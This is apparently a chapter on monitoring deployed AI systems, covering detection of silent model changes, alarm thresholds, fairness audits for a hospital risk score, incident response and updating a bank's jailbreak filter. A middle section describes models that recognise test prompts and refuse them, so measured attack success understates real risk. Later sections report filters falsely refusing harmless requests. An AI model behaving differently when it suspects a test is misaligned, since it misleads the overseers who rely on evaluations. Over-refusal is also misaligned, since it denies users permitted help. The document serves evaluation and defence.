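Abraham and Bucknall explain in *Silent Updates* (2026) that a supplier can change a model, its filters or its hidden instructions without telling the bank. They examined nine suppliers and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one in its safety report.

Customers can check for model changes themselves by comparing output distributions. They record many replies to a few fixed prompts, repeat the prompts later, and test whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same model.

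Some services return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and calculate

S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

A permutation test then shows how large S would be by chance. In laboratory tests, the method detected a single step of further training, and checking a service every hour would cost about $0.14 a year. The researchers monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. No supplier confirmed any of them. Two said they couldn't share details, and two did not reply. The method works only on services that return log probabilities, which only 23% of those surveyed did.

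*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its replies alone. The method uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, most prompts always produce the same first token, but a border input can produce either of the two. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, so the replies become identical. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives three identical replies to one border input 25% of the time, but it does so for each of five border inputs only 0.1% of the time.

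The researchers checked 53 services daily for 23 days, with up to five prompts and three replies to each, and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. In a separate survey of 131 services, they found border inputs for 78%.

*DiFR* (2025) describes another option for a customer with a trusted copy of the model. For each prompt, the customer gets one reply from the supplier and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then ranks the supplier's reply among the others by probability. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) found that this test detected the substitution of a different model more reliably than two alternatives. The *API-TAIL* method (2026) also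 needs just one reply from the supplier to each of a set of ordinary prompts.

These checks show that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it made the system less safe. New hardware alone can trigger one. A check would miss a change to a filter that acts only on harmful requests, because the reply to "x" would stay the same. The bank can use a cheap daily check to decide when to run an extra round of attack tests, but it still needs the scheduled rounds. It should read its contract before testing, because six of the nine suppliers that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that restrict or could discourage benchmarking.

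### Stale tests and models that recognise them

A fixed test set loses value once developers can train on it. Maple and colleagues keep their prompts secret for this reason, and Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests.

Replacing the tests makes new results hard to compare with earlier ones. The MLCommons benchmark reported a resilience gap of 19.8% in an early version and 7.6% in the latest, but the models, requests, attacks and judges had all changed, so Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as an improvement in safety. The bank can keep its results comparable by running the old and new sets together for a month. If the old set gives a success rate of 4% and the new one 9%, the difference comes from the tests.

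A model may also behave more cautiously when a prompt looks like a test. Suppose 4% of attacks would succeed against the bank's assistant in real use, but the model recognises half of the test prompts and refuses them all, so the measured rate is about 2%. If the next version recognises three-quarters of them, the measured rate falls to about 1%, even though real attacks succeed as often as before. Sending tests through ordinary accounts, in the middle of realistic conversations, makes them harder to recognise.

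A related problem may have affected the MLCommons results. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies to attacks than to the same requests stated plainly. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognised the form of a known attack and refused whatever it contained, though they may also have misunderstood the request, or the judge may have made errors. The bank can test its assistant for this by putting harmless requests into the same form. If the assistant refuses those too, it is probably reacting to the form, and the attacks' low success rate is weak evidence that it would resist attacks in a new form.

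## Setting alarm thresholds and finding the cause of an alarm

A monitor raises an alarm when its output crosses a preset limit. A fairness monitor needs two limits. The first is the tolerance, the largest gap the hospital will accept based on its judgement of harm. The second is the statistical threshold, which reflects a judgement about error and sets how strong the evidence must be before the hospital calls someone to investigate.

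A hospital will make avoidable mistakes if it confuses whether a gap is statistically significant with whether it is too large to tolerate. With enough patients, a test can show convincingly that a gap has grown from 2 percentage points to 3, but nobody has to act if the tolerance is 5 points. A measured gap of 12 points may not be statistically significant when there are few patients, but that doesn't make a gap of that size acceptable.

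### What each limit costs

Suppose 50 group B patients return to hospital each week, or 2,600 a year. If the score gets worse for group B, each percentage point added to the gap means 26 more missed patients a year. Correcting the score takes staff time and another round of testing, and it can introduce new errors. If the hospital decides a correction is worthwhile when it would prevent about 130 misses a year, the tolerance is 5 points. Patients should have a say in setting the tolerance because they suffer from the misses, while the hospital pays for the corrections.

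The threshold depends on the cost of investigating a false alarm and the harm done while a real change goes undetected. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe a classic formulation by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev, which minimises

P(false alarm) + λ × (expected detection delay)

where λ is the cost of one week's delay divided by the cost of a false alarm. If a change is equally likely to begin in any week that has not already had one, the best rule is to raise an alarm once the probability that it has happened, given the data so far, passes a fixed level.

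CUSUM doesn't need that assumption. For the version that adds up log-likelihood ratios, a threshold of b guarantees an average run length of at least e^b. The delay is roughly log(γ)/I, where γ is the average run length and I is the evidence that one week of data provides about the change. If the noise is normally distributed, I is half the square of the widening, measured in standard deviations of the weekly gap. The approximate cost per week is then

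F/γ + r × D × log(γ)/I

where F is the cost of a false alarm, D is the cost of a week's delay and r is the number of real changes per week. The cost is lowest when γ = F × I/(r × D).

Suppose a false alarm costs $4,000 to investigate and each week of an undetected change costs $1,000. A real change happens about once in 100 weeks and widens the gap by one standard deviation, so I = 0.5. The best average run length is then 200 weeks, with a delay of about 11 weeks. If a week's delay costs $10,000 instead, the best average run length falls to 20 weeks, which means ten times as many false alarms, but the delay only falls to about six weeks. Doubling the number of patients per week at the original costs would also cut the delay to six weeks, with half as many false alarms as in the first case.

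The e^b guarantee doesn't apply to a CUSUM that adds up the gaps themselves. For that version, the hospital can run the monitor on many simulated streams in which nothing changes and raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough.

### 2,496 tests a year

Suppose the hospital monitors 12 groups on four fairness measures every week, which makes 12 × 4 × 52 = 2,496 tests a year. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, there will be about 25 false alarms a year. If the monitor also detects two real changes, about 25 of the 27 alarms will be false. False alarms also tend to cluster, because the tests share patients and one unusual week can set off several.

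False discovery control limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, use it to flag groups whose disparity exceeds a tolerance ε₀, which they keep separate from the significance level α. Their method starts by giving all n records equal weight, then finds the smallest change in the weights that would bring a group's disparity down to ε₀. The test statistic is

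T = −2 × Σ log(n × wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the new weight of record i. If slight reweighting is enough, T is small and the data are compatible with a tolerable disparity. If the measured disparity is already within the tolerance, T is zero. A single test at the 5% level flags the group when T exceeds 2.71, a cut-off that is accurate for large samples whatever the shape of the data.

To test many groups, Tang and colleagues convert each T into a p-value and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

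1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × α/m.
3. Flag the k groups with the smallest p-values.

Suppose the four smallest of 12 p-values are 0.001, 0.007, 0.012 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.1. With α = 5%, the first four limits are 0.0042, 0.0083, 0.0125 and 0.0167, so the procedure flags three groups. Testing each group at 5% would flag four, and dividing the 5% equally among the 12 tests would flag only one.

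In simulations, the method's 95% confidence regions contained the true disparities in 94% to 95% of runs, compared with 89% to 93% for the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data. However, the simulations tested for false flags with only two groups, which made that test easy.

Tang and colleagues also applied the method to COMPAS with a tolerance of one percentage point, and it flagged Black men under 25. Their abstract calls this a higher "positive prediction rate", but they tested positive predictive value. The result means a high-risk label was correct more often for these men than for white defendants, not that they received it more often. Their proof of false discovery control requires groups that don't overlap, but the COMPAS analysis included overlapping groups, such as Black men and Black men under 25.

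The procedure controls errors within one round of tests, but not over a year of weekly rounds. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that no monitor with a finite average run length can control the false discovery rate at every possible reporting time. If nothing has changed and the hospital reports at the first alarm, every detection in the report is false, however long the monitor ran before that alarm.

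They propose dividing the error rate by the expected monitoring time instead. A hospital that will accept a 10% false discovery rate over an expected 100 weeks would set α = 0.10/100 = 0.001. Their procedure runs one e-detector for each combination of group and measure. With 48 detectors, a single one must reach 48/0.001 = 48,000 before the hospital reports a change, but 24,000 each is enough if two reach it at the same time. The detectors may depend on one another, provided each remains valid when the decision to stop uses data from all of them.

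### Why KAISEN's thresholds did not transfer

*KAISEN*, a study of clinical fairness audits, shows how much a threshold depends on the data used to set it. Roy and colleagues generated three cohorts of synthetic patients, each with a different random seed. Each cohort covered 16 diseases, with 12,000 patients per disease, for a total of 48 runs. Each patient had 15 social characteristics, such as income, insurance and race. The models did not receive these characteristics, but they did receive inputs correlated with them.

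The monitor compared commercially insured patients with those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. It applied CUSUM to the equalised odds gap in 40 successive windows of 1,200 patients. The first eight windows set the baseline. From window 20, the researchers lowered the scores of uninsured and Medicaid patients so that the model missed more true cases. They set the threshold at four, six or eight times the baseline standard deviation, with a fixed minimum.

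| Threshold | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm | Average run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 11 | 10 windows |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 5 | 21 windows |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 3 | 52 windows |

The errors depended much more on the cohort than on the disease. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The average run length of 21 windows doesn't describe any of the three cohorts, since two had no false alarms.

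Errors in the baseline probably caused the false alarms. In the cohort that produced them, the baseline's standard deviation across runs was 4.1 percentage points. If the baseline from the first eight windows is 4 points below the normal gap, each later window adds 3.5 points to the total after the slack of 0.5 is subtracted. The total passes a typical threshold of 31 points in the ninth window after the baseline, although nothing has changed.

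Roy and colleagues attribute the missed changes partly to noise, since a noisier baseline raises the threshold. But the cohort with most of the misses had an average threshold of 33 points, not much higher than the 29 points in a cohort that missed only one change. Seven of the first cohort's changes also went undetected at the lowest setting. With a typical threshold of 21 points and about 20 windows after the change, a miss is possible only if the measured gap averaged less than about 1.6 points above its baseline, so the injected change seems to have barely affected the gap in those runs.

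Three cohorts are too few to show how common such failures are, and synthetic patients can't show how unfair real models are. The practical advice is still sound. The hospital should choose an average run length in advance, set the threshold using its own patients, and set it again when the population changes.

The benchmark also shows why neither the size of a gap nor its p-value is enough to rank alarms. The gap by race averaged 27 points and was significant for 11 of the 16 diseases, while the gap by food security averaged 19 points but was significant for all 16. The gap by age averaged 11 points and was never significant, but the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more.

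Roy and colleagues also tested two corrections. Platt scaling, which adjusts each group's probabilities to match its outcomes, improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs. But it narrowed the equalised odds gap in only 19 runs and widened it in 28. Giving each group its own cut-off after the same scaling narrowed the gap in all 48 runs, from an average of 51 points to a still large 22. Separate cut-offs require knowing each patient's group when the score is used.

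### Alert fatigue

People stop responding to alarms that are usually false. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with 18 machine-learning engineers, many of whom monitored every input and output column of their models. One said of the alerts that "90% of them aren't immediate" and that engineers typically ignore most of them. Some teams silenced alerts, which risks missing a real decline. One team assigned two people to each on-call shift because the volume of alerts alarmed new members. None of the engineers said their company had solved the problem.

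For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners. Respondents complained of false alarms and said that thresholds were hard to set. About 40% said that finding and fixing a problem takes from three days to more than a week. That figure covers every kind of problem, including slow responses and crashes, which are easier to notice than a fairness gap.

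One company in the interviews had a tool that recorded how often engineers ignored each alert. This helps find thresholds that are too low, but an ignored alert isn't necessarily a false one. Someone should investigate a random sample of ignored alerts before silencing any.

Grouping related alarms is safer. At KAISEN's middle setting, the 27 false alarms came from five runs, so many were probably repeats of the same episode. If a laboratory feed fails and sets off 30 of the hospital's 48 monitors, staff should receive one incident with 30 alarms attached. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues lists such grouping as a problem that existing tools have not solved.

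### Severity levels

In the same review, 30 of the 94 sources report organisational and skill gaps, including uncertainty about who is responsible for what. Each alarm therefore needs an owner and a deadline. The hospital and the bank could assign them as follows.

| Level | Hospital score | Bank chatbot | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gap has changed, but its whole interval is within the tolerance | More attacks, but none known to have succeeded | Analyst on duty | Next weekly review |
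| 2 | The interval includes values both inside and outside the tolerance | More attacks succeed in tests | Owner of the model | Start within two working days |
| 3 | The whole interval is outside the tolerance | Customers receive harmful replies | Head of patient safety or security | Start the same day, find the cause within a week |
| 4 | The score misses most high-risk patients in a group | An attacker can trigger payments | Executive who can switch the system off | One hour |

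The deadline should depend on how fast harm accumulates. If the score misses seven more patients a week than it did at launch, and the hospital will accept at most seven extra misses during the investigation, the deadline is one week. Level 1 alarms can wait for a routine meeting. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024) describes one interviewed team that put every failed prediction into a queue, which three people reviewed once a week.

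### The order of diagnosis

The 2026 review found that the most common difficulty, reported in 31 sources, was finding the cause of a problem. A fault can begin in data preparation, the model, an agent's chain of actions, the servers or the application that uses the output. No source in the review monitored all five. One engineer in the 2022 interviews said they had "just sort of poked around" when debugging.

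Running the checks in a fixed order saves time, because the later checks are meaningless if the records are wrong or the model has changed. The change that set off the alarm probably began soon after the CUSUM total last stood at zero, so that is the period to look up in the log of software updates.

1. Check for a logging or data fault. Compare a sample of logged inputs and outcomes with the original records, and count missing values and late outcomes in each group. Some errors are obvious, such as a negative age, but a few missing values can still produce plausible scores. If the logs match the originals and are complete, go on.
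2. Check for a change of model or configuration. Send stored inputs from launch through the live system. If the outputs differ by more than the system's normal random variation, the model, a cut-off or an instruction has changed. If they don't, the cause lies in the new cases.
3. Check the composition of each group. Divide its members into types of case and compare the error rates within each type. If these are the same as at launch but the proportions of the types have changed, the group's composition explains the gap.
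4. Check the relation between inputs and outcomes. Compare people of the same type with the same score. If their outcomes now differ from those at launch, the relation has changed, or the care prompted by the score has altered the outcomes.
5. Check for an attack campaign. Ordinary changes affect many unrelated people, whereas the failures in a campaign are concentrated in similar requests or linked accounts. If leaving those out returns the failure rate to normal, a campaign is the likely cause.

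The 2022 interviews support starting with the data. The data problem engineers encountered most often was outcomes arriving late, followed by missing or corrupted data, with gradual natural drift last. A bank should still check for attacks while it checks the logs, because an attacker won't wait for the log check to finish. Suppose harmful replies rise from 15 a week to 60, the stored prompts give the same results as before, and 45 of the 60 replies went to a dozen new accounts that sent nearly identical requests. The other 15 match the usual weekly number, so those accounts probably caused the rise.

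Investigators shouldn't stop at the first cause they find. KAISEN included an automatic diagnostic that attributed each gap either to the model's reliance on misleading inputs or to errors in the recorded outcomes. It was right in all 144 controlled cases. When both causes were present, it named only one of them each time, one cause in 21 runs and the other in 27. When given the wrong input columns to examine, it missed the model's role in all 48 runs and reported no material disparity in 36 of them. A clean result from such a tool is therefore useful only if it comes with a list of the inputs examined.

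### One alarm from start to finish

At launch, the readmission score flags 70% of returning patients in group A and 68% in group B. The hospital tolerates a gap of up to 5 points. When an alarm later sounds, the CUSUM total was last at zero eight weeks earlier. Since then, the score has flagged 280 of 400 returning patients in group A (70%) and 216 of 400 in group B (54%). The gap is 16 points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 23, so this is a level 3 alarm.

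The team compares the logs with the original records and finds that one clinic's feed has stopped sending the number of previous admissions. Most of the clinic's patients belong to group B. With the missing values restored, the score catches 24 more group B patients, for a total of 240 (60%). The fault explains 6 of the 14 points that group B has lost.

The team then runs 500 stored records from launch through the live system. Every score and decision is the same as before, so nobody has changed the model or its cut-off.

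Next, the team divides group B's returning patients into routine and complicated cases. At launch, 80% were routine, and the score caught 73% of those, compared with 48% of the complicated ones. Now only 60% are routine. If the score still caught the same share of each type, it would catch 0.6 × 73% + 0.4 × 48% = 63% of this new mix. The change in mix therefore accounts for another 5 points.

That leaves 3 points, all from complicated cases. The score now catches 65 of 160 such cases (41%), down from 48%, but the fall is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. Complicated patients with the same score also return about as often as they did at launch, so there is no good evidence that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. The unusual records don't cluster around any member of staff, and nobody has an obvious reason to manipulate the score.

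The team records the last 3 points as unexplained and keeps monitoring them. Repairing the feed should reduce the gap from 16 points to about 10. That is still twice the tolerance, so the hospital also has to decide what to do about a score that works poorly for a growing share of group B.

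## What to do after a confirmed alarm

Once the data feed works again, the hospital still has a gap of about 10 percentage points. The score catches 60% of group B's returning patients, down from 68% at launch. With 50 group B patients returning each week, it misses four more a week than it did at launch. The hospital can limit that harm today, but repairing the cause takes longer. The main responses follow, from fastest to slowest.

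| Response | Cause it repairs | Time needed | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | None, but it stops all harm from the model | Minutes | Loss of all the model's benefits | The fallback does better than the model |
| Rollback | A bad update | Minutes, if the owner kept the old version | Loss of the update's improvements | The old version does better on the same recent cases |
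| Restricted use | None, but it removes the worst failures | Minutes to hours | Lost service | Failures stop and do not appear elsewhere |
| Human review | None, but it limits harm from any cause | Hours | Staff time | Reviewers catch cases the model misses |
| Filter update | A new kind of attack | About a day | False refusals | New variants fail and harmless requests pass |
| New thresholds | A cut-off that no longer suits a group | Days | More false positives or lower accuracy | The gap narrows on new cases |
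| Retraining | New kinds of cases, or a new relation between inputs and outcomes | Weeks to months | Data, testing and new errors | The new version does better on later cases |

### Human review and restricted use

The score does worst on complicated cases. Each week it misses about 12 complicated group B patients who later return. Suppose nurses check every complicated patient the score does not flag. There are about 200 of these a week across both groups, so at ten minutes each the checks take 33 hours a week. If the nurses recognise half of the patients who will return, the share of returning group B patients who are caught rises from 60% to 72%.

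Nurse reviewers may simply agree with the score. To check, the hospital can hide the score from them for a random sample of patients and compare the results. If the nurses do better without it, the hospital can restrict the score to routine cases, where it still catches 73% of returning group B patients.

For the bank, restricting use usually means removing one of the assistant's abilities. If an attacker can make the assistant trigger payments, the bank can disable the assistant's payment function and let it keep answering questions. The bank should then rerun the successful attacks and check that attackers have not moved to another function, such as changing a customer's address.

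### Rolling back and pausing

A rollback puts an earlier version of the model back into service. It undoes a bad update, but it does not help when the problem comes from a change in the conditions where the model is used. The hospital's model gave the same results on the 500 stored records as it did at launch, so the launch version is still in service. Reinstalling it would not help, because the mix of patients has changed.

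A rollback can make things worse if an update coincides with a change in patients. Suppose an update raises the share of complicated group B cases that the score catches from 48% to 55%, while the share for routine cases stays at 73%. In the same month, routine cases fall from 80% to 40% of the group's returning patients. The score now catches 62% of the group's returning patients (0.4 × 73% + 0.6 × 55%), down from 68%, so staff may blame the update and roll it back. But the old version would catch only 58% of these patients. Staff can avoid this mistake by running both versions on the same recent cases.

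Rolling back a safety filter also restores its old weaknesses. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, updates in production. The filter's F1 score, which is out of 100, falls when it misses attacks or wrongly blocks prompts. The sixth update raised F1 from 69 to 97 on attacks disguised in mathematical symbols, and returning to the fifth version would lose that gain. Each version starts from the same base model rather than the previous version, so Sangfor can discard a bad one without carrying its errors forward.

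Pausing the model stops the harm it does, whatever the cause, but also removes its benefits. The score identifies 35 returning patients a week in group A and 30 in group B. If nurses working without it would find 20 in each group, a pause would close the gap but leave 25 more patients a week without support. Pausing makes sense when the fallback is better than the model, or when one more failure could do serious damage.

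### Changing the thresholds

If the score still ranks group B's patients well but flags too few of them, lowering the group's cut-off helps. Suppose 500 group B patients go home each week and 50 return. The lower cut-off raises the true positive rate from 60% to 70% and the false positive rate from 5% to 9%. The hospital then flags five more patients who return and 18 more who do not, so it needs 23 more nursing places a week. Recalibrating the probabilities is less dependable, as both the KAISEN audits and the surgical scores showed.

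*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports eight evaluations of group-specific thresholds, covering criminal justice, income, law-school admissions (twice, with the same data), consumer loans, farm loans, healthcare and education. The method, from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, chooses thresholds that equalise a statistic across groups while maximising balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that the model gets right.

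The study covers 21 pairs of a model and a domain. The new thresholds narrowed the demographic parity gap in 9 of the 14 pairs that started above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 that started below 5. They also narrowed it in 2 of the 3 pairs that started between 5 and 20, all from healthcare. The table gives examples in percentage points. Gradient boosting is a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

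| Data and model | Gap before and after | Before and after with better measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | 35.1 → 3.0 | – |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | 38.5 → 18.7 (groups of 30 or more) |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 30.2 → 37.3 | 30.2 → 7.8 (groups of 30 or more) |
| Student grades, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.5 → 0.7 (thresholds set on separate data) |
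| Healthcare use, random forest | 8.9 → 25.3 | 8.6 → 3.7 (thresholds set on separate data) |
| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 → 3.1 | – |

Most of the failures came from how Narla measured the gap or set the thresholds. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest groups, however small they are, and the COMPAS test data included only one Native American defendant. All six COMPAS and census models improved when groups with fewer than 30 records were left out. The random forests failed because they fit their training records almost perfectly, so thresholds chosen on those records worked poorly for new people.

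Among the nearly fair models, the largest increase was only 2.2 points, and a gap close to zero can't shrink much. Equalising error rates did more damage, raising one model's equalised odds gap from 7 to 18 points in the farm-loan data.

The gap between groups can also shrink while every group is treated worse. On the consumer loans, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. New thresholds cut that ratio to 0.97 by raising predicted defaults from under 4% to about 40% in every quarter, although only 20% of borrowers default. Part of this increase may come from the switch to balanced accuracy, but Narla did not run the comparison that would separate the two effects.

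Narla then simulated a CUSUM monitor that started when each adjusted model went into service. The monitor added up how far the gap exceeded 11 points (a limit of 10 plus a slack of 1) and raised an alarm when the total passed 10. After a stable period, a simulated shift moved each gap 60% of the way back to its original size.

- **Nine pairs** set off an alarm within two steps of deployment, because the new thresholds had never brought the gap below 10 points.
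- **Five pairs**, all using the law-school data, set off an alarm seven or eight steps into the shift.
- **Seven pairs** never did. They included both farm-loan models, whose gaps the thresholds had widened but which stayed under the limit.

These counts describe how the monitor behaves. Because the simulation fixed the size of each shift, they don't show how often such repairs fail in practice. Some early alarms also came from very small groups. The census model in the table had a gap of 37 points with those groups included, but only 8 points without them, which is below the limit. A hospital that changes its thresholds should restart its monitor the same day and set a minimum group size.

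### Overriding decisions with a shield

New thresholds may close a gap on average but leave it open in a particular month. Runtime enforcement uses a program called a shield, which tracks the gap as decisions are made and overrides some of them to keep it within bounds.

Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, compute one by working backwards from the end of a fixed run of, say, 100 decisions. Ending within the permitted gap costs nothing, and ending outside it costs infinitely much. For each earlier step,

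expected cost = average over possible next cases of min(cost after keeping the decision, cost after overriding it + price of the override)

The shield chooses the option with the lower penalty each time. It guarantees that the gap will be within the limit at the end of every run, not just on average. In tests, models without a shield exceeded the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, while models with a shield never did.

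With a limit of 10 points, the average loss of accuracy was at most 9% for demographic parity but ranged from about 2% to more than 50% for equal opportunity. An equal opportunity shield also needs to receive outcomes as it makes decisions, so it can't be used for a score whose outcomes take 30 days to arrive.

A guarantee for each run does not extend to several runs combined. Suppose a bank rejects its first 100 applicants, of whom one is from group A and 99 are from group B. It then accepts the next 100, of whom 99 are from group A and one is from group B. The gap in acceptance rates is zero in each run, but overall the bank has accepted 99% of applicants from group A and 1% from group B. Recomputing the shield after each run, taking past decisions into account, kept the demographic parity gap within its limit in all the simulations.

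*Energy Shields for Fairness*, by Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), makes the overrides random. The further the gap is from its target, the more likely the shield is to override a decision that would widen the gap. For example, if the probability is four times the square of the gap, it is 4% at a gap of 10 points and 36% at 30. This shield keeps the gap within a wide range with high probability and moves it towards a narrower range over time. Over 500 decisions, it made about 25 overrides and ended with an average gap of 2.6 points, while the recomputed shield made six and ended at 7.2 points.

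If the model's approval rates keep changing, the energy shield can guarantee only that the gap stays within a range, not that it settles at a target. A shield that starts late also needs more overrides to correct a gap. Cano and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic Fairness* that decision number t can move a running average by at most 1/t, so after 10,000 decisions one override changes an overall approval rate by at most 0.01 percentage points.

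Critics can fairly object that a shield treats individuals differently to correct an average. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on shields, gives an example in which a model accepts 50% of group A and 35% of group B in its first 1,000 decisions. A recomputed shield would then allow it to accept 72% of group B in the next 1,000. The people rejected in the first period gain nothing, and someone with an identical record may be accepted only because they applied later.

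A shield is easier to defend for placing advertisements than for allocating nursing visits, where an override may take a visit away from a sicker patient. Cano and colleagues suggest that when experts make the final decision, a shield could adjust the model's recommendations before the experts see them. The guarantee then depends on the experts following the adjusted recommendations.

### Updating a safety filter

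When a new jailbreak gets past the bank's filter, the bank may have only a few examples to learn from. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful example from each of six jailbreak strategies and had a language model write 1,000 variations per strategy. They trained a filter on these variations and on harmless requests. Attack success fell by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for altered versions that the filter had not seen.

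Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the test was easier than real use because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection. The method also depends on someone noticing the first successful jailbreaks.

Sangfor uses a similar process in production. Security staff confirm a new threat and supply about 30 examples, which language models use to write about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts. The system keeps every prompt that the current filter classifies wrongly or with low confidence, plus some easy ones, and trains a new version of the filter on them. The new version goes live only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. After two failed attempts, people take over.

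Ming and colleagues report that an update takes 16 to 24 hours, including two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. These times don't include how long an attack went unnoticed. From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data.

An update can reduce false refusals as well as attacks. The original filter blocked 67% of harmless role-play prompts, while the updated one blocked 1.7% and caught just as many harmful ones. The easy examples help keep false refusals low. An update against gambling requests wrongly blocked 1.5% of harmless gambling prompts with these examples and 8.8% without them.

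Filters also need routine updates. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a detector trained on one month of data got worse over the next nine. Regular retraining on its own labels kept it up to date, because the attacks changed slowly. A sudden new attack is riskier, because if the detector labels it harmless, retraining will reinforce the mistake. Sangfor has people confirm new threats partly to keep attackers from corrupting the training data.

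The bank should measure false refusals by group as well as overall, because the overall rate can hide a rise in a small group. According to *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), mentioning a demographic group can be enough to make a model refuse a harmless prompt. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues found in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) that three safety filters flagged web sentences mentioning transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as those mentioning cisgender people.

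Changing the filter's sensitivity does not solve this. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) points out that lower sensitivity gives speakers of a dialect fewer false alarms but less protection from abuse. Higher sensitivity does the opposite. After any change, the bank has to check both false alarms and missed abuse for the same community.

### Retraining, and repairs that conflict

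Retraining is slow because it needs outcomes from the new conditions. The hospital sees about 20 returning complicated patients from group B each week, so collecting 500 examples would take 25 weeks. The benefit is also uncertain, since retraining helped some of the Android malware detectors and harmed others. The hospital should compare the new version with the current one on cases more recent than the training data.

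Adversarial training adds attacked inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) used it on two models that predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. It raised balanced accuracy under attack by 8 and 11 points. The attack had also widened the gap between men and women, and adversarial training prevented most of that increase. Without an attack, both models still gave men a positive prediction about 18 points more often than women, almost the same gap as before adversarial training.

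Rivas and Frank then added a limit on that gap during training. A middle setting cut the gap under attack by about half and cost 3 to 5 points of balanced accuracy. It also reversed the equal opportunity gap. In the simpler model, without an attack, the true positive rate had been 17.3 points higher for men. The limit lowered men's rate by 15.8 points and raised women's by 4.5, which gives

17.3 − 15.8 − 4.5 = −3.0

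The gap closed mainly because men did worse. A 3-point reversal could be chance, since results varied by more than that between the three training runs. But at the strictest setting, women's rate under attack was 20 points higher in one model and 23 points higher in the other.

Adversarial training can also widen gaps in robustness. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 22 image classifiers and found that the more robust ones tended to have larger gaps between image classes. Earlier research described in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) found that training against larger image changes increased the variation between classes.

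Image classes differ from groups of people, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Suppose adversarial training raises adversarial accuracy from 51% to 63% for 90% of users and lowers it from 41% to 33% for the rest. Overall adversarial accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, but the gap between the two groups grows from 10 percentage points to 30.

Fairness repairs can weaken robustness. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites evidence that these repairs can move training cases closer, on average, to the decision boundary, which makes attacks easier. The owner should therefore rerun both the fairness and the robustness tests after repairing either property.

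### A response plan

The hospital should write its plan before the first alarm and name a deputy for every role. For the level 3 alarm described earlier, the plan could look like this.

| Deadline | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Head of patient safety | Open an incident record and have nurses take over complicated cases |
| Day 2 | Data engineer | Restore the missing field and rescore everyone discharged in the past 30 days |
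| Day 3 | Discharge nurses | Call the patients whom the corrected score flags |
| Day 7 | Owner of the model | Report the causes and compare possible repairs |
| Day 10 | Clinical lead, with a patient representative | Choose a repair |
| Day 21 | Tester from outside the model's team | Run the tests for return to service |
| Day 45 | Head of patient safety | Circulate the written review |

The head of patient safety can pause the score at any point without waiting for a committee. Legal deadlines for reporting an incident run separately.

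Suppose the hospital chooses a lower cut-off for complicated cases in both groups, which does not require knowing a patient's group. Before the score handles those cases again, it has to pass four tests, with pass marks set in advance:

1. When the tester deletes the number of previous admissions from a record, the system reports an error instead of a plausible score.
2. On recent cases that nobody used to choose the cut-off, the gap between groups A and B is at most 5 points.
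3. The extra flags fit within the available nursing places.
4. Gaps by sex and age have not widened, and small changes to a record do not flip more decisions than before.

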